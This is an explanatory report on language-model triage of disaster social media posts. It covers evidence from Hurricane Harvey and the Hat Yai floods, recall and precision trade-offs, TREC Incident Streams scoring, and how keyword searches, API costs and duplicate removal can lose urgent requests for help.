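# Language models for humanitarian information triage: missed urgent reports and human review

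## What humanitarian triage is and why it is automated

Humanitarian triage is the sorting of reports that come in after a disaster by subject and urgency. Many of these reports now arrive as social media posts. Some are urgent requests for rescue, medical help, evacuation or essential supplies. Others are casualty reports of people who are dead, injured, trapped or missing. Both are mixed in with news links, prayers, rumours, complaints and weather photographs, and most of the posts need no action.

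Emergency agencies, volunteers and researchers use software to separate the few urgent posts from the many others. Increasingly, that software is a language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The danger is that a person may never see a post the model wrongly discards.

### Who posts and who reads

In November 2025 a flood trapped residents of Hat Yai, a city in southern Thailand. One woman wrote on Facebook that the water had reached the second floor and that food and drinking water were running out, according to The Thaiger's *Viral video shows Thai men risking lives on wires*. She also wrote, "I can't contact any rescue unit," and named her road and the temple opposite.

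Mihunov, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Twitter in disaster rescue*, surveyed 195 people who had asked for rescue on Twitter when Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston and the surrounding area in 2017. Three quarters said they used social media because it was easy. A third had an unstable phone signal, and 26% could not get through to 911, the US emergency number. The respondents were not representative of the city. Nearly all spoke English, and 81% owned their homes, compared with 43% of Houston residents. The sample came from a survey company's panel, which may explain part of the gap. However accurate a filter is, it cannot find people who do not post.

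Several groups read incoming reports. Dispatchers answer emergency calls and send out crews. Emergency managers run the operations centre of a county, state or country, and aid agencies look for places that need food, shelter or medicine. LaLone, Toups Dugas and Semaan (2023), in *The Technology Crisis in US-based Emergency Management*, argue that American agencies still expect requests for help to come by telephone, while residents use whatever is on their phones. Volunteers now respond to some of these requests. The Cajun Navy, a loose group of private boat owners, travels to disaster areas to help people who ask on social media, against the wishes of emergency managers. LaLone and colleagues surveyed 126 emergency managers and found that 60% did not know how to write a policy for working with groups that form online, or would need help to do it.

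Volunteers of this kind do a large part of the rescuing. Among the Harvey respondents, 53% said relatives or friends had rescued them, 40% named an individual volunteer and 28% the police or fire department (people could give more than one answer). The person who most needs to see an urgent request may therefore be a volunteer with no access to any official system.

None of these readers can keep up with the whole stream. Researchers studying Harvey tracked more than a million tweets over 15 days. At ten seconds a post, reading a million would take about 2,800 hours, which would require about 23 people working eight-hour shifts on all 15 days. Busy periods would require more people because posts don't arrive evenly.

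Few agencies have 23 people to spare. In *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) analysed 153 survey responses collected in 2022 from emergency professionals in the United States and Europe. A lack of staff or management support was chosen by 36% as the most critical barrier to using social media in an operations centre, ahead of unverified information at 29%. More than 60% of the answers about roles described people doing several jobs at once. Fewer than 20% of responses listed continuous monitoring as a use of an agency's social media tools, and 24% listed monitoring during an incident. In many places, then, the realistic alternative to a filter is someone checking the stream when they have time.

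### What people expect when they post

The public has long assumed that someone monitors social media for calls for help. *Expectations of Emergency Response for Tweets & Status Updates* (Losavio, 2010) reports a 2010 American Red Cross online survey of 1,058 adults, in which 69% said emergency responders should monitor social media and 74% expected help to arrive within an hour of an online appeal.

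Newer figures come from Germany, where *Increasing adoption despite perceived limitations of social media in emergencies* (Reuter, Kaufhold and colleagues, 2023) compared representative surveys from different years. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of people who expected emergency services to monitor social media regularly changed little, from 58% to 62%, but the share who expected a response within an hour fell from 53% to 31%. The American and German figures don't form a trend, because the countries differ and expecting a reply is different from expecting a rescue.

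Most respondents also prefer calling to posting. In 2021, 78% of the German respondents preferred to call 112, the European emergency number. This fits what the Harvey survivors described, and it matters for triage because some people post only after they have tried to phone for help and failed.

### What "missed" meant after Hurricane Harvey

A widely repeated claim is that nearly half of these appeals go unread when there is no filter. Security Magazine's *Federal Authorities Missed Nearly Half of Social Media Distress Calls during Harvey* (2018) attributed this figure to the Kinder Institute for Urban Research at Rice University. According to the article, researchers had found some 5,200 rescue requests on Twitter, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had missed 46% of them.

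In the study, the institute was instead checking FEMA's estimates of property damage, according to Rice University's announcement, *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018). The 46% is the share of damage reports from Twitter that FEMA's estimates left out. The 5,200 rescue requests came from CrowdSource Rescue, a website that volunteers set up during the storm.

Villegas and Martinez (2021) describe the method in a later journal version, *Lessons from Harvey*. They extracted addresses from calls for help that people tweeted during the flood in Harris County, which contains most of Houston. They treated each address as a sign of damage to that parcel of land, then compared the parcels with FEMA's initial estimates. Between 36% and 53% of the damage estimates from Twitter were missing from FEMA's.

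The addresses behind the headline came from distress calls, but "missed" meant that a property was absent from a damage estimate, not that nobody had read the call or come to help. A family in the missing 46% could have been picked up by a neighbour within the hour, while one in the other 54% could have waited all night. The finding is good evidence that posts hold address-level information which official models lack, and that an agency could have it within hours, but it doesn't measure how often reports were missed.

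The survey by Mihunov and colleagues comes closer to a baseline. Of the people who asked for rescue on Twitter, 70% said they got a response that way and 43% said they got assistance, compared with 59% and 38% of those who called 911. The survey relies on survivors' memories, collected in January 2019, more than a year after the storm, and leaves out people who died waiting. It also can't separate posts that nobody saw from posts that somebody saw but could do nothing about, and 29% of respondents said they had not known whether their tweets reached first responders.

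### One post, from collection to action

Suppose someone in a flooded town writes this (the post is invented, but close in content to the one from Hat Yai):

> water on the stairs now, 4 of us up here with grandma and she's out of insulin. nobody picks up. green house behind the temple on canal rd, pls share

To get from there to a boat, the post has to survive six steps.

*Collection* comes first. A program requests posts from the platform that contain certain words or hashtags, or that come from a certain area. This post has no hashtag and contains neither "flood" nor "rescue", so a narrow search will miss it, and no later step can recover it.

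*Sorting* puts the post in a category. A person immediately recognizes an urgent request for evacuation and medicine. A model might classify the post that way, or it might file it under complaints about the phone network.

*Extraction of details* picks out the parts of the sentence a crew can use: five people or perhaps four, one elderly, insulin, a green house, a temple, Canal Road. The address must still be matched to a point on a map, which is harder if the town has two temples, as it may.

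*Ranking* determines which posts people read first. The system gives each post a score, and those above the alert threshold go to the review queue, where people read them. If an urgent post about insulin is 900th in the queue and volunteers have read only 300 when the water rises another metre, it is a missed report, just as if the model had discarded it.

In *human review*, a person reads the post, usually with the model's label beside it, and confirms or corrects the label. They may also write back to ask for a missing detail, such as which temple the sender means. *Action* is whatever follows, such as sending a boat, calling the nearest clinic, or noting that neighbours have already helped.

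Losses build up along this chain. If collection, sorting, extraction and ranking each keep 90% of the urgent posts they receive, only about 66% reach a reviewer. Testing the sorting model alone measures just one of those four losses.

Parts of this process were in use during the Hat Yai floods. The Star's *Hat Yai flood crisis escalates as 3,000 red-zone cases need urgent evacuation* (2025) reported that the official count of requests for help through all channels passed 40,000 on 26 November, with 77,000 people affected. Thairath Online's *'Teng' Reveals Using System to Sweep Flood Data from Social Media* (2025) reported that on 25 November the leader of Thailand's People's Party described volunteers and developers searching social media and using AI to sort 20,000 messages by risk group, patients and location before passing them on.

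The army and rescue teams also took requests through Jitasa.Care, a web page where people marked their position, gave the number affected and listed what they needed, according to The Nation's *Jitasa.Care aids Hat Yai flood victims with real-time location-based assistance* (2025). Because people enter these details in a form, much of the sorting and extraction is already done. Only people who know about the page and can load it can use it, so free-text messages still matter.

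### From keyword lists to written definitions

The oldest automatic filters passed on every post containing a word that someone had listed as a sign of trouble, such as "trapped", "rescue" or "SOS". These filters cost little to run, and anyone can see why they picked a given post. But they also pick up posts that use the words in other senses, such as "trapped in a meeting", and they miss people who describe their situation in other words. Adding hashtags to the list doesn't solve these problems. Only 25% of the Harvey respondents had put a hashtag in their request, and the most popular one, #HurricaneHarvey, was also used by news outlets covering the storm.

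Trained classifiers used examples instead of the list. People labelled posts from past disasters by hand, and a program learned which word patterns went with each label. From about 2019, researchers usually started with a model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned a good deal about language from general text, so they only had to adjust it with labelled disaster posts (a step called fine-tuning).

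Lei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management*, survey dozens of systems of this type. Some only classify posts as related to a disaster or not. Others sort posts by kind of information, detect rescue requests, pick out place names or rank requests for help. One project, CrisisTransformers, trained its models on a large collection of crisis tweets and then fine-tuned them for particular tasks. The weak point of the approach is that its labels come from earlier events. The next disaster brings a different hazard, different place names and quite possibly another language, and nobody has time to label new posts while it is happening.

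Models that generate text can avoid this problem. An operator describes in ordinary sentences what counts as an urgent request and asks the model which posts fit. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets definitions but no labelled examples. Changing a category now takes a minute of typing instead of a week of labelling. The systems in the survey by Lei and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so their scores are of little use for judging current models. Older methods are still used too, and often a keyword search first selects the posts that the language model will read.

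### Counting the errors

If 200 of 10,000 posts are truly urgent, the base rate (the share of urgent posts in the stream) is 2%. In this example, a filter passes 800 posts to a person and discards the rest.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Discarded | 40 | 9,160 | 9,200 |
| All posts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of urgent posts that the filter passes on, which here is 160 of 200, or 80%. The other 40 are missed reports. Precision is the share of passed posts that are urgent, which here is 160 of 800, or 20%. The other 640 are false alarms.

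Reviewers are much better off with the filter, even at a precision of 20%. They read 800 posts instead of 10,000, and one in five is urgent instead of one in fifty. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the filter handles correctly, is close to useless here because a filter that discards everything scores 98%, while this one scores 93.2%.

Precision depends on the stream as well as the filter. Suppose only 20 posts in 10,000 are urgent, and the filter still catches the same share of them and wrongly passes the same share of everything else. It now finds 16 urgent posts and raises roughly 650 false alarms, so precision drops to about 2.4%. Precision measured on a test set rich in urgent posts therefore greatly overstates the precision to expect on a real stream where they are rare.

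Researchers often fold recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean and runs from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The filter in the table has an F1 score of 0.32. A much more selective filter that passed only 50 of the original 10,000 posts, 40 of them urgent, would have 80% precision, 20% recall and the same F1 score. Reviewers would see only ten false alarms, but 160 urgent posts would go unread, compared with 40 under the first filter.

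## What responders need and what each kind of error costs

Whether the first filter above is worth its extra false alarms depends on what responders could do with the 120 more urgent posts it finds and on who bears the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### What makes a report actionable

Much research on disaster posts is about what they add to situational awareness, the general picture of what has happened and where. A post can add to that picture without giving a responder anything to act on. Zade and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test, actionability. *Mitigating information overload in social media during conflicts and crises* (Kaufhold, Rupp and colleagues, 2019) summarises this as getting the right information to the right person at the right time. Relevance varies with the responder's role and field, so the text alone isn't enough to judge whether a post is actionable.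 News that a bridge is out matters to an ambulance driver heading for it, but matters little to the manager of a shelter across town. It is no longer useful to the driver either once they have found another route.

British emergency services have a more concrete standard. A crew reporting from the scene of an incident goes through six headings whose initials spell ETHANE. (For a major incident they put an M in front, to declare that it is one.) The invented post about insulin covers more of the list than most posts would:

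| ETHANE element | What the post gives |
|---|---|
| Exact location | A green house behind the temple on Canal Road, but not which temple |
| Type of incident | Flooding, which the reader has to infer |
| Hazards | Water on the stairs |
| Access | Nothing |
| Number of casualties | Four or five people in danger, one of them elderly and out of insulin |
| Emergency services | None reached so far; a boat and medicine needed, by inference |

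Crews learn this format in training, but people caught in a flood have not. Some gaps in their reports are more serious than others. A crew can set out without knowing the best way in, but it has to know where to go.

Emergency professionals complain about location information more than almost anything else. Five of the 11 people whom Purohit and colleagues interviewed after their survey raised it. One county planner described writing back to people who had left out their location and finding that some did not want to give it to the government. Pictures can supply other missing details. A meteorologist in the same study valued videos because they show how deep the water is and whether it is entering houses. Those details cover two ETHANE elements that the text may not mention.

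### Dispatchers, emergency managers and aid agencies

A dispatcher needs an address and enough detail to choose a crew, and a volunteer with a boat needs much the same information. An emergency manager needs to know which districts are worst affected, and forty vague posts from one district may help with that more than a single precise one. An aid agency planning the next day's deliveries needs to know what people lack and roughly where they are. It can usually wait a few hours for this information, but not when people lack something urgent, such as insulin.

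Direct evidence on these differences is thin. Purohit and colleagues compared local agencies with regional and national ones, but only 5% of the responses about respondents' fields came from non-governmental organisations. Respondents from local agencies put a higher value on social media for judging the extent of a disaster. Across the whole sample, most respondents gave social media a "very high" value for three of four purposes, including analysing a disaster's impact, but not for analysing what victims need. The researchers suggest this is because feeding and sheltering people is a specialised job, while many more people need the general picture. If so, the average emergency manager's view is a poor guide to the value of a request for supplies, because the person who would act on it works elsewhere.

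Kaufhold and colleagues saw a similar split inside single organisations. They built a system that gathers posts from several platforms, filters them and groups the rest into alerts, then interviewed 21 people, mostly from fire services in Germany and Poland. Some had seen only a demonstration, while ten had taken part in field trials at the Dortmund and Hamburg fire departments, where the users included the press office, the head of the dispatchers and the strategic planners. Interviewees asked for a separate view for each job, such as one for the press office and another for staff who track the situation.

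### Who pays for each error, and can anyone undo it?

When a system discards an urgent request, the sender suffers nearly all the harm. Nobody at the agency knows about the error, so nobody there corrects it. The sender may still get help by posting again, getting through by phone, or having a neighbour share the post. But people who think help is on the way have little reason to keep trying, and the Harvey survey found that many people couldn't tell whether help was coming.

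A request filed under the wrong heading is easier to recover than one the system discards. If the insulin post goes to the people who track phone outages, one of them may notice it and forward it, so the request is delayed rather than lost. But if nobody opens that folder until the flood is over, the family is no better off than if the system had discarded the post. Allowing several headings per post lowers the risk, since one correct heading is enough to get it to the right reader.

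Setting a post's urgency too low is also an error that can be corrected for a while, because the post is still in the review queue and someone will get to it if the queue shrinks. In the first hours of a flood, however, the queue usually grows. The error is easy to overlook afterwards because the post appears in the agency's records as collected, correctly classified and kept.

If a report loses its location, the responder knows that someone needs help but can't send any. Writing back can fix this if the sender has battery left and is willing to answer. A wrong location is worse than a missing one because nobody thinks to ask about it until a crew arrives at the wrong place. The system that Kaufhold and colleagues tested took positions from GPS data, the outline of a town or the wording of the post. One interviewee wanted the map to show which method produced each marker, since only the GPS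 positions are accurate.

Responders can't recover the time lost to a late alert. In the Dortmund trial, one participant complained that results were often hours or days old and came more from press offices than from ordinary users. Other participants said the alerts were mostly no faster than other media and control-room systems, with exceptions such as road closures. By default, the system excluded posts more than two hours old. This limit keeps out stale news, but it would also exclude a request from a family that asked for a boat three hours ago and is still waiting, even though the wait makes their request more urgent.

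A false alarm takes a reviewer a few seconds to check and delays everyone further down the queue. At ten seconds a post, the 640 false alarms in the earlier example would take about an hour and three-quarters. A false alarm does no further harm if the reviewer recognises it, but if the reviewer mistakes it for a real request, a boat goes to a house where nobody needs it and someone else waits longer.

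#### Hoaxes and requests already met

Outdated rescue requests are false alarms that even a perfect reader would pass on, because the text looks exactly like an urgent request. Most accuracy figures don't count them as errors, since a person labelling an old post for a test set will label it as a plea for rescue without knowing whether the family was already safe. Casualty reports go out of date in the same way. A volunteer group that Purohit and colleagues interviewed had collected reports of missing people on social media after a cyclone in Mozambique, and later used the same channels to tell people that most of those on the list had been found.

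A crew that responds to an outdated or invented request makes a wasted trip when it could have been helping someone else. A phone call or a reply to the sender can prevent this, if there is time. Automatic checks are riskier. Kaufhold and colleagues gave each post a quality score that reflected the author's follower count, whether the account was verified, and whether the post had links and pictures. Three participants noticed that messages from authorities and the media tended to score higher than those from citizens. Possible eyewitness reports ended up below press reports that were hours or days old. A person asking for rescue may well have few followers and no picture to post, so a filter like this, used to screen out hoaxes, can also cause responders to miss real reports.

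Counting how many people report the same thing has a similar weakness. Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff (2022), in *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End*, point out that a claim with little support from other posts may be important or may be dubious. Rescue requests will often have little support because only the people in the house know they are there. Heavy repetition is also an unreliable sign of urgency, since people can go on sharing a request long after a neighbour has dealt with it.

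### The case against chasing recall alone

Maximising recall seems best because reviewers can correct a false alarm in seconds but may never see a request that the model discards. However, reviewers have limited time, and every false alarm uses some of it.

Which of the two filters from the earlier example helps reviewers find more urgent posts depends on how many posts they have time to read. The first filter passes on 800 posts, 160 of them urgent, and the second passes on 50, 40 of them urgent. If reviewers read posts in no particular order and have time for 300, they will find about 60 urgent posts with the first filter and 40 with the second, so the filter with higher recall is better despite its false alarms. If they have time for only 100, they will find about 20 with the first and 40 with the second. At 200, they will find about equal numbers with either filter. Good ranking would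 improve the first filter's results because reviewers would reach the urgent posts sooner.

That argument depends on reviewers continuing to read at the same pace. Too many alerts could plausibly also make people stop paying attention, but the evidence from Kaufhold and colleagues supports a narrower claim. They cite a 2017 survey of 477 US county emergency managers in which a feeling of information overload made managers less likely to adopt social media, while tools that group messages made them more willing to use it. So overload can deter agencies from using social media, but the interviews don't show whether staff who already use it begin to ignore alerts. One interviewee expected people to dismiss alerts for a different reason, saying they "will not take it seriously" when a threat is only potential.

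The heaviest load in the trials came during the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017, when the system recognised up to 160 alerts. The fire department did not simply want fewer alerts, since one had let it prepare for a train carrying thousands of protesters. Two users also searched Twitter directly during the summit because that was sometimes faster, and in the interviews participants suspected that the filters were removing too much. They asked for better grouping, a way to mark alerts as read, a sound when a new one arrived and a map on which the markers didn't overlap. Most of these changes would make each alert easier to handle, which would ease the conflict between recall and overload without discarding anything more.

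None of this evidence shows how many false alarms responders would accept to avoid one missed report. Purohit and colleagues asked survey respondents about uses, value and barriers. Kaufhold and colleagues' guiding interview questions covered first impressions, usefulness and missing features. Neither group asked respondents to weigh one error against the other, so the people who design evaluations have had to choose the weights themselves.

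### How TREC Incident Streams turned priorities into numbers

The most detailed attempt to do so was Incident Streams, which ran from 2018 to 2021. It was a track at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams sorted tweets from past emergencies, and the organisers compared the results with human labels. TREC's 2020 guidelines describe a focus on local incidents over major disasters, although the collection came to include hurricanes and large wildfires.

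Each system assigned every tweet one or more of 25 information types and a priority score from 0 to 1. The organisers converted the scores into four levels: low up to 0.25, medium up to 0.5, high up to 0.75 and critical above that. Buntain and colleagues report that, by the end, assessors had labelled 136,263 tweets from 98 events. In the early editions, about 10% of the tweets that remained after filtering were actionable and high-priority.

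The organisers called six types "actionable" because tweets of those types had the highest average priority:

- requests for goods or services
- requests for search and rescue
- calls for people to move, such as evacuations
- reports of emerging threats
- reports of new incidents within the larger event
- reports that a service is available

This meaning of "actionable" is looser than the one Zade and colleagues proposed, because it applies to a whole type of post regardless of who is reading. The list also fits humanitarian triage imperfectly. An announcement that a shelter has opened counts as actionable, but none of the 25 types is specifically for casualty reports. Assessors gave first-hand observations one of the lowest average priorities, and they rated weather forecasts highest among tweets with pictures. Those priorities are more useful to someone following the whole event than to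 someone deciding which house to visit next.

#### The alert-worth formula

In 2019 the organisers scored systems on a measure called accumulated alert worth. *I-AID* (2020), a paper about a tweet classifier, sets out the formula. A system raises an alert when it gives a tweet a priority of at least 0.7. Each tweet then earns or loses points, and the final score gives equal weight to two averages:

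$$\text{alert worth} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average over tweets that deserve an alert} + \text{average over all others})$$

| | System raises an alert | System stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet deserves an alert | 0.3, plus up to 0.7 for correct types | −1 |
| Tweet does not | Between 0 and −1 | Up to 1 for correct types |

The 0.3 is a flat reward for a correct alert, whatever information types the system chose. An alert with the wrong types therefore counts as a partial success, while a missed report counts as a complete failure. Penalties for false alarms grow logarithmically and stop at −1. TREC's 2021 scoring script still used the 0.3, along with a weight of 0.75 for actionable types as against the others.

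Before averaging, a missed report is penalized no more than the worst kind of false alarm, but the averaging gives tweets that deserve an alert more weight when they are rare. If 200 tweets in 10,000 deserve an alert, each of them carries 49 times the weight of any other tweet, so one missed report counts as much as 49 false alarms at the full penalty. If only 20 deserve one, the ratio is 499 to 1. Responders didn't choose these ratios, which follow from the base rate and would change from one disaster to the next.

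The 2019 systems did badly on this measure, with a median score of −0.92 on tweets that deserved an alert. Since a caught tweet earns between 0.3 and 1, the median system can have raised an alert for only about 4% to 6% of these tweets. Several systems scored −0.99, which means they almost never raised an alert. The *I-AID* classifier was the first to score above zero on these tweets, with 0.20, but its overall score was −0.15. Its average on all the other tweets must therefore have been about −0.51, so it found more urgent tweets but also raised many false alarms.

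By 2021 the scoring script no longer calculated alert worth, although it still lists that measure's two weights at the top. One of the replacement measures compares the 100 tweets that a system ranks highest for each event with the best possible 100. A critical tweet counts 15, a high-priority one 7, a medium one 3 and a low one 1, and the script divides each value by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the tweet's rank. A critical tweet is therefore worth 15 in first place, about 2.3 in 100th place and nothing in 101st. This roughly matches the situation of a reviewer who has time to read only 100 posts.

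#### One run from 2021

The script that TREC published for 2021 includes the results of a run (one system's complete set of answers) from a team at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, scored on 55,843 labelled tweets from 26 events. On the six actionable types, the run's average accuracy was 95%, but its recall was 36% and its precision was 20%.

| Actionable type | Tweets | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
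|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods or services wanted | 391 | 98% | 49% | 17% |
| Search and rescue wanted | 106 | 99% | 33% | 6% |
| Calls for people to move | 1,197 | 97% | 46% | 32% |
| Emerging threats | 3,389 | 87% | 44% | 21% |
| New incidents | 1,115 | 95% | 9% | 5% |
| Services available | 2,009 | 96% | 37% | 40% |

Search and rescue has the highest accuracy in the table and close to the worst precision. From the published scores, we can calculate that the system put 628 tweets under this heading, of which 35 belonged there and 593 did not, and missed another 71 that did belong. That makes 664 mistakes in 55,843 tweets, or 98.8% accuracy. As in the earlier example, a program that put no tweets under this heading would score higher, with only 106 mistakes and 99.8% accuracy.

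The organisers wrote in a script comment that recall was their main concern and that a small amount of noise was an "acceptable cost for good recall". Here there was much more than a small amount of noise, with about 17 false alarms for every rescue request found, and recall was still only 33%.

A tweet without the right heading could still have reached a reader through a high priority score, but probably few did in this run. For tweets of the six actionable types, the correlation between the system's priority scores and the assessors' was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. On the top-100 measure, the run averaged 0.42 out of 1, ranging from 0.20 for a shooting in Brooklyn to 0.86 for a tornado outbreak. According to Buntain and colleagues, the NJIT team's results on information types were similar to those of the leading teams, but its results on priorities were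 weaker. The leading teams had trained one model for both tasks, while NJIT treated them separately.

The organisers could generally afford only one assessor per tweet, so they could not measure how often two people would agree on a label. The meaning of "critical" may also have changed. In earlier years about 1% of tweets received that label, but in the first round of 2021 more than 10% did. The organisers suggest that a new way of collecting tweets may have brought in more serious ones, or that assessors may have applied the label less strictly.

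Assessors could not read whole streams, so from 2020 they labelled only tweets that at least one competing system had ranked near the top of one of its lists. They never saw urgent tweets that every system ranked low, so those tweets don't count as missed. When the organisers labelled tweets further down the lists in 2021, F1 scores for sorting fell on all 13 events they compared. The 33% recall on rescue requests is therefore probably too high, even for the systems of that time. Those systems also predate current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a filter built today would miss.

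## Urgent posts lost before the model reads them

The TREC scores measure how well systems sorted tweets that the organisers had already collected. Some people in danger never post, and some urgent posts are lost before a model reads them. The search may miss them, a spending limit may cut the search short, or a cleaning step may delete them.

### Keyword searches

Most collection starts with a search for listed words or hashtags. *CrisisLex* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) measured how much this leaves out in six disasters from 2012 and 2013, including Hurricane Sandy and floods in Alberta and Queensland. For each disaster, the study compared tweets found with a keyword list chosen by other researchers to tweets gathered by location alone, using the coordinates that some phones attach. Paid online workers judged whether tweets were about the disaster, reading about 10,000 per disaster,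 half from each set. On average, 85% of the tweets found by keyword were about the disaster, but only 33% of the relevant tweets from the affected area contained any of the keywords.

The Queensland list helps explain the gap. It had four entries (#qldflood, #bigwet, "queensland flood" and "australia flood"), and its recall was 18%, the lowest of the six. The word "flood" alone would match posts about floods anywhere, so people who write such lists tend to add a place name. This keeps out irrelevant posts, but it works better for finding posts by people describing the event from outside. A resident whose stairs are under water has no reason to name the state. The keyword samples also contained more tweets from news organisations and fewer eyewitness reports than the location samples.

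The 33% is recall for all posts the workers counted as relevant, including prayers and other indirect mentions. Recall for urgent requests alone could be higher or lower, because a plea for a boat may be more or less likely than a prayer to contain a listed word.

Posts are often filtered again after the first search. *CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) started with about 24 million tweets from Hurricane Harvey and kept 458,453, or 1.9%. More than half of the original tweets were retweets. The rest were filtered using a list of words to keep, such as "flood" and "rescue", and a list of words to exclude, such as "spotify" and "music". A family's request for rescue could therefore be excluded because it said they were stranded above a music shop. Such losses matter little for the project's aim of estimating flood damage by ZIP code, but they would matter a great deal if someone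 reused the filter to look for people.

*AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter based on place names. After the earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, the team collected 94 million tweets by keyword within a month, then kept the roughly two million that mentioned a location such as a province or district. Most of the other 92 million surely needed no action, but they could have included pleas that gave only a street and a building, which a local crew could have used.

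### The price of access

Platforms also limit how many posts anyone can collect. In 2014, Twitter's public stream returned at most 1% of all tweets. If a query matched more than that, the researcher got a random sample of the matches, in which urgent posts were no more likely to appear than others. Adding keywords could therefore bring in new tweets but drop some that a shorter list would have caught.

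On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that free access would end within a week. The earthquakes struck four days later. According to TIME, hundreds of volunteers helping the rescue effort tried to contact the company to find out what would happen.

In 2026, X (formerly Twitter) charges $0.005 for each post read. Pay-per-use customers can read up to 3 million posts a month, and anyone who needs more has to negotiate an individually priced Enterprise contract. The table applies the pay-per-use rate to the collections described above, although the two larger ones would exceed the limit.

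| Collection | Posts | Cost at $0.005 each |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly limit | 3 million | $15,000 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 24 million | $120,000 |
| Türkiye earthquakes | 94 million | $470,000 |

Small projects may pay less under X's pay-per-use pricing than they did before. The previous plans cost a flat $200 or $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Reading 20,000 posts, the number of messages Thai volunteers sorted during the Hat Yai floods, now costs $100.

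Posts can also be lost because X requires prepayment. When the credit runs out, X blocks further requests until someone buys more. Customers can set up automatic top-ups, but these happen at most once every five minutes and stop if the balance reaches zero. A disaster produces a sudden surge of posts, which could use up the credit and halt collection during the emergency.

X's pay-per-use agreement also limits what a rescue project can do. It is for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few end users, and it forbids storing location data separately from the post it came with. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that access is still free for "for-good public utility apps", but it is unclear whether a volunteer group searching for pleas for help would qualify. Axios' *Twitter won't make government agencies, public services pay for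 automated tweets* (2023) describes an earlier exemption for public services, but it was for sending out alerts, which doesn't require reading residents' posts.

### How removing duplicates can delete a household

After collecting posts, researchers commonly remove near-duplicates. In *Microblog Retrieval for Post-Disaster Relief* (2017), 50,068 English tweets remained after this step, out of about 100,000 from the Nepal earthquake. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) justifies the removal on the grounds that duplication adds no information. That is true of a shared headline, but two households at different addresses can describe the same danger in the same words. People may copy a neighbour's post because it got an answer, or fill in a template that a volunteer has shared.

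Here are two invented posts:

> Family trapped on roof at 14 Canal Road, water rising fast, elderly people and children, please send boat

> Family trapped on roof at 27 Canal Road, water rising fast, elderly people and children, please send boat

*Utilizing Microblogs for Assisting Post-Disaster Relief Operations via Matching Resource Needs* (2020) compares tweets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two posts share divided by the number of different words in the two together. The comparison ignores very common words. If the result is above 0.8, only one of the posts stays. Without "on", "at" and "and", each of these posts has 15 words. They share 14, and together they contain 16:

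$$J = \frac{14}{16} = 0.875$$

The program therefore deletes one of the pleas, even though the only word that differs is the house number.

If the second family lived at 27 Temple Road, the posts would share 13 words out of 17, for a similarity of 0.76, and both would be kept. They would count as duplicates under the rule in *CrisisMMD* (2018), a collection of disaster tweets with images, because its threshold is a cosine similarity above 0.7 and theirs would be 13/15, or 0.87, if every word had equal weight.

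Removing near-duplicate posts may discard a household's call for help because it resembles an earlier one from another household. The method in *CrisisLTLSum* (2022) goes through each group of tweets in time order and removes any that closely match an earlier one. *CrisisFake* (2026) instead treats posts as near-duplicates if their first 14 content words match, even if they end with different addresses. It also leaves out posts of fewer than eight words, which would exclude "Trapped on roof, 14 Canal Road, help".

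These rules come from research datasets, where repeated tweets can inflate test scores and no one's rescue depends on the posts that are removed. A live system could instead group similar posts and show a reviewer every address in the group. This would save nearly as much reading time without deleting anyone's request for help.

### Pictures, voice messages and people who don't post

A text search can't find a plea in a voice message or in a photograph of a handwritten sign. Research has paid little attention to such posts. *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 355 papers, 91 of which presented new collections of crisis posts. Of those collections, 81 contained only text and 63 came only from Twitter. Al-Emadi and colleagues processed 627,000 images from the earthquakes, but checked them for building damage.

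Buntain and colleagues report that the TREC assessors gave tweets with images a higher average priority than tweets without them (0.62 against 0.49). Weather forecasts got the highest ratings, so the difference doesn't show how many pleas for help a text-only system would miss.

A public search cannot find posts in private groups and family chats, whatever words they contain, so someone in the group has to pass requests on. Local volunteers in these groups may therefore hear about cases that an agency's system never collects.

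People without power, signal or an account can't post. Al-Emadi and colleagues limited their analysis to Türkiye because little social media data was available from Syria, where the earthquakes killed at least 8,476 people. Xiao and colleagues found that their system estimated almost no flooding in Houston-area ZIP codes that lacked local posts and service calls, even where flooding had occurred. A district with no posts may be safe, or its phone network may be down. The maps that Al-Emadi and colleagues made for responders do distinguish "no reports" from "low".

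### Why measured recall is too high

Suppose there are 200 urgent posts. Collection catches 60% of them, and the model finds 90% of those it receives. These figures are illustrative.

$$\text{overall recall} = 0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.54$$

The model receives 120 urgent posts and finds 108, so a test on the collected posts gives a recall of 90%. Recall across all 200 urgent posts is only 54%. Of the 92 missed posts, 80 never reached the model, so even a perfect model would recover only the other 12.

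Al-Emadi and colleagues tested their language model on 500 tweets drawn from the two million that named places, and its recall was 0.72 across reports of missing people, shelter posts and general requests for help. That figure excludes pleas that the keywords missed or the location filter removed, so recall over all such posts was probably lower.

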